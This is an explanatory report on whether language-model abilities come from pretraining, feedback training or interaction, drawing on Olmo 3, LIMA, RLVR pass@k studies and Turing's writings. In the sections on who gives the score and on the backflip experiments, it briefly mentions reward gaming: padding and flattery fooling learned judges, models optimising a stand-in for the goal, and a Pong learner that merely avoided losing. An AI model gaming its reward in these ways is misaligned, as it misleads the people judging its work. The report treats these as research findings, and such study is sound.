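# How far machine learning systems acquire capabilities through human feedback and social interaction

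## Text, feedback and interaction as sources of what a system can do

Machine learning systems such as chatbots acquire their abilities through training that draws on several sources. A system first learns to predict a large, fixed body of text. People, other models or automatic checks then rate what it produces, and further training shifts it towards whatever they rate highly. Some systems also learn by exchanging messages with people or acting alongside other systems. Artificial intelligence researchers disagree about how much each source contributes. Psychologists have long had a similar dispute about how far children need other people to learn to speak and reason.

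Suppose a student asks a chatbot why there are infinitely many prime numbers, and it explains Euclid's proof clearly, with extra detail at the step where students tend to get lost. The system could have learned the proof from text, since many textbooks contain it. It probably learned to answer the question, instead of continuing it with more questions of the same kind, from examples of good answers. The extra detail could have come from raters who preferred patient explanations, from tutoring sessions in the text, or from training on conversations with students who said they were lost. The answer looks the same in each case, so identifying the source requires looking at how the developers trained the system.

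### From predicting text to answering questions

Olmo 3 is a good model to follow from start to finish because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, publishes its full training process, unlike the companies behind the leading chatbots. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe every stage of training for the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

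Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts text and no one responds to its output. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of a text T tokens long, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. If the model gave the true token a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is log 100, or about 4.6. The objective has no separate term for proofs or explanations, but a model that can predict the next line of a proof must have learned something about how proofs work.

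The developers of Olmo 3 first trained it to predict text, using 5.5 trillion tokens. They then continued the same training on about 100 billion tokens of chosen text, heavy in mathematics and code, and merged the models from two such runs. The model's average on a group of mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7 without anyone rating its answers. It fell to 61.4 after a further stage that taught the model to handle long documents.

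Some of the text Olmo 3 learned from was shaped by feedback given to an earlier model. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed in instructions with answers and written-out reasoning. For the long-document stage, they also had OLMo 2 Instruct, an older chatbot already trained on preferences, write exercises, some of them as dialogues between a professor and a student.

Training on prediction produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares a base model with one that was trained further. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute built by training Llama 3.1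 further, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually starts with demonstrations, which are examples of good behaviour that the model imitates. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it is computed only on the tokens of the answer. Olmo 3 used about 2.25 million prompts at this stage. Some came from people's real conversations with chatbots, but other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers.

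Imitation needs a good answer to copy. Comparison needs only a judgement that one answer is better than another, which is often much easier to get. In the classic recipe, which OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then fit a reward model, which predicts such choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

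P(A preferred to B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for A as an answer to x. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher than B, it predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A reward model therefore ranks answers, but no fixed score marks an answer as good enough or true.

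With scores in hand, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, receives a score and becomes more likely to write what scored well. The objective, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets it out in slightly different notation, is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the answers y that the model itself writes to prompts x. In the second term, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the copy's. It is zero when the two agree. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want. If training pushes hard enough on an imperfect score, the score keeps rising after the answers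 have stopped getting better, a danger Lambert calls over-optimisation.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, describes the work as split between a generator, which produces attempts, and a trainer, which uses their scores to update the parameters. Olmo 3's version compares several attempts at the same prompt and favors those that score better than the rest of the group. If all the attempts get the same score, the developers discard the group because there is no difference to learn from. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails, and it must succeed occasionally at a problem for the method to work.

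Olmo 3 departs from the classic recipe in both its preference data and its reinforcement learning. The developers built 200,000 preference pairs without raters. For each prompt, they took the preferred answer from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family. They then trained on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Learning from the contrast between good and bad answers improved Olmo 3, even though further training to imitate the strong model's answers had made it worse. The developers then ran reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts without the drift penalty and saw no over-optimisation. One likely reason is that many of the scores came from automatic checks, which are harder to exploit than a reward model.

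| Test | After demonstrations | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

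These scores, from Ettinger and colleagues, suggest that post-training helped some abilities far more than others. Instruction-following scores nearly doubled, mathematics improved by twelve points, and knowledge barely changed or fell slightly. But the scores begin only after the model had been trained on demonstrations. The developers tested the base model under a different set-up, so there is no comparable figure for the effect of that training, which was quite possibly the largest step.

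### Who or what gives the score

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, distinguishes between scores from a person, a learned judge and a program. Human feedback consists of people's ratings, comparisons, corrections or comments on the system's own output. Lambert puts a serious budget for such data at $100,000 to $1 million, which most academic groups cannot afford. The feedback also tends to reach the system indirectly, because developers fit a reward model to people's choices and the reward model then scores the output in their place.

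In AI feedback, a model replaces the person who judges answers. It may compare two answers or mark one against a list of criteria. Olmo 3's preference pairs required almost no judgement, only knowledge of which of two models was bigger. Several recipes from 2026 instead train a set of specialist models, which then act as teachers to a single student model. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten each.

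A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of tests that a piece of code has to pass. No human judges the output during training, though somebody usually had to write the problem and its answer beforehand. The guide warns that padding and flattery can fool a learned judge, and that if a program checks a stand-in for the real goal, training will produce a model that is good at the stand-in. The chatbot's proof also shows the limits of automatic checks, because a program can verify that a formal proof is valid but cannot check whether a student would follow the explanation. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3's developers used a model as the judge instead.

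### What counts as a capability

A capability must be defined before it can be attributed to text, feedback or interaction. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) treats a capability as a specification of expected behaviour that a model meets to some degree, so an evaluator measures how often the model fails instead of declaring it broken after one mistake. This report adds conditions to that definition. A capability here is a task that the system can do to a stated standard under stated conditions, including how many attempts and how much help it gets.

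Whether training appears to create a capability or elicit an existing one can depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem in a single attempt. With 32 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. (Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.) Now suppose that reinforcement learning raises the single-attempt rate to 80%. From the same data, someone who counts single attempts will report capability creation, meaning that the model can now do something it could not practically do before, while someone who allows 32 attempts will report elicitation, meaning that training made an existing ability easier to obtain.

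A model's measured performance also depends on how many tokens and attempts it is allowed. Ettinger and colleagues let each model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, and they note that some rivals would probably do better with a higher limit. K2 V2, for example, can use 128,000. Their AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts, which gives a steadier estimate of success on a single attempt but doesn't show how well a model would score if only one of the 32 had to be correct.

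### Three things called "social"

People call learning "social" in three quite different situations: when someone scores the learner, when the learner takes turns with a partner who responds, and when it watches or works with others.

Of these sources, scoring provides the least information. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, the model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a single score for the whole answer, which ends the episode. The answer has no effect on the next prompt. A rater also can't use the score to point out a specific problem, such as a confusing third line in a proof.

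In an exchange, the partner's next turn depends on what the learner has just done. If a student tells a chatbot that she doesn't follow a step in a proof, the chatbot has to deal with that objection. Systems can also learn by watching or working with others, without scores or conversation. A robot can learn to open a drawer by watching a person do it, and simulated agents can learn to divide up a job. Evidence about one of these sources is weak evidence about the others. For example, if ratings improve a chatbot, it does not follow that chatbots need partners to talk to. Pretraining text is hard to classify because it is social in origin and full of people's conversations, but it does not change in response to what the model does.

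The mathematician Alan Turing anticipated most of this before there was anything to train. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he started from the idea that human intelligence develops only with suitable education, and looked for an analogous way to teach machines. Part of his answer was to score their behaviour with signals that stood for pleasure and pain. He also remarked that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. Sterrett, in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, points out that he meant isolation from other people, not from the world. On this account, a person spends some twenty years absorbing the techniques of others and may then add a few discoveries, so the search for new techniques belongs to the community as a whole. Turing thought that a wolf born with a human cortex would gain little from it unless the mutation spread through a small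 community of wolves that already had speech.

Turing (1950) proposed building a machine like a child's mind, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state, its education and its other experience. He had taught one such child machine a few things using rewards and punishments, but by methods he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also argued that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because if the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess the text and receive a blow for every wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels too, such as orders in a symbolic language. He concluded from Helen Keller's case that education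 can work by almost any means, provided that teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

Turing's limit still applies. When a rater chooses between two answers the model wrote, the choice carries at most one bit, so 200,000 choices would fit in a 25-kilobyte file, which is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens of text used in training. Yet twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of a million, if the million items are already there. Unlike Turing's child machine, which began with blank pages, a modern model has learned from a large body of text before anyone rates its answers, and how much feedback can do depends on what it learned.

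Researchers disagree about where a model's capabilities come from, and hold four main views. Some think that pretraining supplies nearly all of them and that feedback only brings them out. Others argue that enough training on feedback creates capabilities that the base model could not show in practice. A third view, rooted in the study of children, is that a learner needs a partner who responds to it, and that neither text nor scores can replace that partner. A fourth is that automatic checks, other models and the system's own attempts can entirely replace live human input in training.

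## The view that pretraining supplies the capabilities and feedback brings them out

The superficial alignment hypothesis gives feedback the smallest role. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, its word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution here is a subset of what the model could plausibly write. On the web, a question may be followed by a joke, a second question or a careful answer. A base model has learned to produce all of these, and post-training makes it pick the careful answer.

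If post-training teaches so little, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without ratings or reinforcement learning. They chose 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 58% against Google's Bard and in 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. It could hold a coherent conversation although its training set contained no dialogues, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

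These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so the raters preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. They were also judging which answer they liked, on prompts such as requests for travel plans, where clarity and good organisation matter a lot. The result is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can be taught with few examples, but much weaker evidence about whether the same is true of solving hard problems.

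### Few examples, few parameters, or only a prompt

*LIMO* (2025) extended the argument to competition mathematics. Its model, fine-tuned on 817 worked solutions, scored 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on MATH, an easier set of problems. The solutions were long and detailed, so they contain more information than their number suggests, but still too little to teach anyone mathematics from scratch.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train only 13 added parameters. The model then solved 91% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because the added parameters take up only 26 bytes, nearly everything the model used to solve the problems must have been in its weights already. Training on demonstrations needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.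 One plausible reason is that a demonstration trains the model to copy its wording as well as its method, while a score only marks which of the model's own attempts worked.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a post-trained Llama 2 model with its base model without changing any parameters. They had the post-trained model write answers and checked, token by token, what the base model would have written next. The post-trained model's token was the base model's most probable one in 77.7% of cases and among its three most probable in 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and in refusals. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of post-training. At every step the base model was given the post-trained model's answer so far, which made its next token more likely to match. A single early token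 can also determine the rest of an answer, as when "Sorry" replaces "Sure".

Lin and colleagues then ran a fairer test, in which base models had to write whole answers. They gave each model a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing general instructions and three model answers in the style of a polite assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 3.33 without the examples and 4.74 with them, against 4.67 for Meta's version trained on human feedback. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 stayed slightly behind its trained counterpart, at 4.33 against 4.47, so the method seems to need a strong base model. Post-training can also make a model lose knowledge. With the prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, whereas the post-trained version denied it. The researchers thought that training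 might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

For reasoning, changing how outputs are sampled from the base model can provide some of the improvement that training does. The algorithm in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses extra computation to search for answers that the base model considers highly likely as a whole. It uses no training or outside score, yet its single answers were about as accurate as those of a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method.

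### Before and after human feedback

Most of this evidence concerns demonstrations or automatic checks. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a more direct test, in which OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after training it with human feedback. The base model averaged 73.7% and the trained model 74.0%. Multiple choice suits this comparison because a base model only has to pick a letter. OpenAI found it hard to compare written answers fairly, because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

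Although the average stayed flat, scores on some exams changed considerably. They rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad exam. They fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT mathematics and from 90.9% to 84.1% on SAT writing. Some of the change is probably noise, since a single exam has few questions, but a flat average doesn't show that human feedback left each ability unchanged.

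Exam scores also can't separate what a model represents internally from what it answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured both in six base models and their post-trained versions. He measured internal representation with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a model's internal states. In every model, probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly, both with and without a negation. Several base models still answered badly when asked whether the statements were true, and post-training corrected their answers. This result is very nearly what the hypothesis predicts.

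In Laubrock's other main test, by contrast, post-training on average made models' answers worse at separating German texts written by people from those written by AI. Probes could also tell these texts apart, but the models' answers often ranked them in reverse. Laubrock also tried adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data. The answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but began to rank chat messages in reverse. So post-training can make a model use its knowledge worse even when it leaves that knowledge in place.

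### How long a program the base model still needs

Examples, parameters and prompts come in different units, and words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague enough for both sides to claim the same result. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure. A task T, in their definition, consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are school mathematics problems and a correct answer scores 1. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P that achieves it on average:

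C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems with no outside help would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate. Now let the program use a model's weights θ for free:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

This is the conditional complexity, and the amount by which the model shortens the program is the information it holds about the task:

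I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks that would otherwise need a long program, a short one is enough if it can use a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no principled cutoff between short and long, so they measured the whole trade-off between length and score.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any working program sets an upper limit on its length. The researchers built such programs in the three ways already described. Some contained compressed examples and trained the model on them when run, others contained a small set of extra weights, and others a compressed prompt. The researchers counted the bits in each script and its data, but not in standard software libraries, which put the older arguments on a single scale. Prompts gave the best scores for the shortest programs, examples for medium ones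 and extra weights for the longest.

They tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo 3 on school mathematics, English-to-French translation and exact instruction following. On their own, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. More than half of those bytes were the script that loads and runs the model. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

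Base models needed far longer programs than post-trained models to reach their own best scores. The smaller Olmo 3 needed about 600 kilobytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for instructions, and SmolLM3's mathematics score kept rising until about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of SmolLM3, so a program of that length could replace all of the model's weights. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores little, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues concluded that less than a kilobyte was enough for high performance.

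Pretraining mattered most. With the best program, the smaller Olmo 3 scored only 1.1% in mathematics when its weights were random, against 67.6% after pretraining. Post-training shortened the program and also raised the best scores the researchers found. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on the instruction test. The post-training data for both models included the training problems for these two tests, which could account for part of the effect.

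The method has other limits. A shorter program may exist that nobody has found, so the figure in gigabytes could be too high. Nobody can measure I itself, because that would require knowing the shortest program that works without any model. Program length also doesn't measure the effort of finding the program. A prompt of a few hundred bytes may have taken a long search through a large dataset to find.

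### Many attempts at the same problem

A simpler way to look for hidden ability is to let the base model try again and again, and to compare its pass@k with the trained model's. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A test's pass@k is the average pass@k of its problems. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it measures what share of the problems the model can solve at all, given some way to recognise a correct answer.

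Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, it has a 60% chance of solving each of 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is more than eight times as accurate as the base model on the first try. By the 24th attempt the base model has solved more problems, and by the 100th it has solved nearly all of them, while the trained model has still solved only 70%. Training has made most of the problems much easier for the model to solve and left it unable to solve the rest.

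Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family and with up to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of hard quantitative problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also overtook the trained ones on tests of coding and of reasoning about images.

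With so many attempts, a model could reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests. On the AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions high probability, which suggests that it could have written them itself, though this check covered only two problems.

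By contrast, a Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of post-training can add new ways of reasoning, so their evidence supports a narrower claim than LIMA's. In their experiments, a model that learned only from scores on its own attempts did not get beyond what it could already do.

Part of the reason, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is that training has nothing to reinforce on problems the model always fails. The same limit can make a model lose solutions it could previously find. If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time and training samples eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can then settle on a wrong approach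 before the model samples the rare correct one.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that the crossover must happen under certain conditions. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. Training shifts weight towards strategies that do well on average, and because the weights must add up to one, the others lose weight. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in first-try accuracy makes the model less likely to solve some problem. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, the base model must outperform the trained one at large enough k. The theorem doesn't apply when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. More importantly, the proof can't establish that reinforcement learning only redistributes existing abilities, because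 it assumes a fixed list of strategies that training can neither add to nor improve.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think that models make real gains even as the curves fall. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts), but it can make the model's answers less varied. They trained a Qwen model for 20 passes through the same problems. On two hard tests, the last 15 passes raised average first-try accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems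 with no success in eight attempts, where the model could learn only which attempts to avoid, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

This weakens the case for a ceiling, but a model may still be able to solve a problem that it fails 256 times. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Controlled experiments with chess and synthetic tasks can provide better evidence because the researchers know exactly what the base model was trained on.

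### Scores that keep rising with more examples

The original hypothesis implies that a small set of examples should exhaust what post-training can do. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, up to 10,000, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

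P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so the examples never stop helping, though accuracy can't pass 100%. Formatting errors nearly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

They also showed how LIMA's evaluation could mislead. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. GPT-4o was evidently rewarding the chatbot style, and human raters might make the same mistake.

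Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never required scores to stop rising. Their definition includes a target score, and going from good to excellent may take much more information than getting to good. The larger Olmo 3 reached 78.4% in mathematics with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. This reply defends the hypothesis by weakening it to the claim that a pretrained model needs little additional information to perform strongly. It leaves open how much of the remaining improvement has to be learned in post-training. Raghavendra and colleagues' results also partly favour pretraining, since the models that started better at a task stayed better however many examples they all received.

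Lambert takes a position between the two in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. He thinks post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine and spend months improving the aerodynamics, and the best teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. His group raised the average score of the model OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged. But he considers the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong as stated, because post-training can make changes that are far from superficial. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and improve its scores on many other tests.

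Lambert admits that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. That assumption may be sensible for a developer deciding what to train next, but as a theory it risks becoming impossible to refute, because almost any skill has some precedent in trillions of tokens of text.

### What cheap access is worth

Feedback matters even if the strongest form of the view is correct. The base model in the worked example can solve 99% of the problems in 100 attempts, but this is useful only to someone who can pick out the right answer. A programmer with good tests may be able to do that, but a student who asks why there are infinitely many primes cannot, and she would have to read about twenty attempts, on average, to reach the first correct one. For her, training that raises the chance of a correct first answer from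 5% to 42% turns a useless tutor into a sometimes useful one, wherever the ability came from.

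## The view that training on feedback creates new capabilities

Feedback can teach an untrained system, which it could not do if it only brought out abilities the system already had. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used feedback to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. The robot's neural network started with random parameters and had no examples to copy. They watched pairs of clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

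While the researchers made their choices, a reward model learned to predict them, and the robot practised using the model's scores. At no more than two bits each, the 900 responses would fit in 225 bytes. That may be enough to convey a goal, but it is far too little to set the parameters of a neural network. The robot learned how to move its joints through extensive trial and error in the simulator.

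People can also reward partial progress. Early in training no clip shows a backflip, but one clumsy hop may tip further backwards than another, and choosing it rewards the robot for moving towards a flip. In the driving game Enduro, a learner trained on the game's own score made little progress, because random play rarely overtakes another car. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and a learner trained on their choices did better.

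The amount and timing of the feedback mattered. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), the same method produced only one backflip with 350 human labels. Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving feedback as the learner's behaviour changed, because feedback from the start of training alone could lead to strange behaviour. At Pong, one system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies.

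Feedback clearly created a new capability in the backflip case, but that doesn't settle the dispute about chatbots. An untrained language model would almost never write anything that earned a reward, so developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model. Whether feedback gives a pretrained model any new capabilities is still an open question.

### How small gains compound

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each step right a quarter of the time. It will get all ten right about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the whole solution about 35% of the time. Practice would then let the model regularly solve a problem it had almost never solved, though it could already do each step some of the time.

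The usual training method also gives the most weight to correct answers when they are rare. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) shows that with pass-or-fail scores, if a model solves a problem with probability p, each correct attempt has a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one a weight of −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 50%, these weights are 1 and −1. At p = 1%, they are about 10 and −0.1. Mroueh also proves that repeated rounds of an idealised version of this training settle at a higher success rate than the model started with, provided the starting rate was above zero.

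Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Invisible Leash?* that idealised training with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. If developers then replace the frozen copy with the newly trained model and train again, the factor applies again. If the factor is two, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million would reach 51% after 20 rounds and 97% after 25. In practice the first rounds are the obstacle, because training can't make a correct answer more likely until the model has happened to write one.

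### What a model can practically reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to say when such growth counts as something new. They start from the best possible result of training with reward R and drift penalty β:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the pretrained model's probability for answer y to prompt x, q is the probability after training, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists use the same form for systems that minimise free energy, with low energy in place of high reward. For two answers a and b, it implies

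log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + (R(a) − R(b))/β

Suppose a correct answer is 1,000 times less likely than a common wrong one but receives one more point of reward. With a penalty weight of β = 0.2, the wrong answer remains about seven times more likely, but with β = 0.1, the correct answer becomes 22 times more likely. A modest change in the penalty can therefore make it look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared, although the change only reweights answers that the model could already give.

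Reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero, but language models almost never give any output a probability of zero. Even a model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰ of writing any given 100-token proof. If any probability above zero counted as a capability, nearly every model could already do nearly everything. Li and Liu therefore use "accessible support", which they define as "the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce under finite budgets". Training that makes behaviour within this set more reliable is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation.

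A polite tone is usually well within what a model can already produce. So is a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts, even though making it reliable can raise test scores a great deal. Other solutions lie behind what Li and Liu call a barrier, because they need a long run of unlikely intermediate steps. Li and Liu think reward alone can't get a model past this barrier, and that it also needs something that changes how it produces attempts, such as search, scores for intermediate steps, or tools. Demonstrations from a stronger model can also add behaviour that the student would never have produced, so the name of the training method doesn't determine whether a capability is new.

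Li and Liu may underrate plain reinforcement learning. Their formula treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. In the ten-step example, practice on easy problems gets the model past the barrier on hard ones without search or tools. Whether real models do this is an empirical question.

### Chess moves before and after training

Chess is convenient for studying whether training on feedback creates new capabilities because each position has few legal moves and a program can check them. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then used demonstrations to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward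 only if every move was correct. To see what reinforcement learning changed, they sampled a model's reasoning 128 times per puzzle and used the samples to estimate the probability of each legal move.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. The researchers describe the raised moves as "nearly absent" before training. Yet a move with a 4% chance appears in about half of all sets of 16 attempts, so many of these cases could be elicitation of an existing ability. The larger models' pass@16 hardly rose, and sometimes fell slightly.

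Pretraining strongly predicted the outcome. Shen and colleagues fitted the share of puzzles solved on the first try as

score ≈ f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C/C₀)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computation spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, g, until scores approach their ceiling. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the later score was between 0.93 and 0.99 in size, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. A language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

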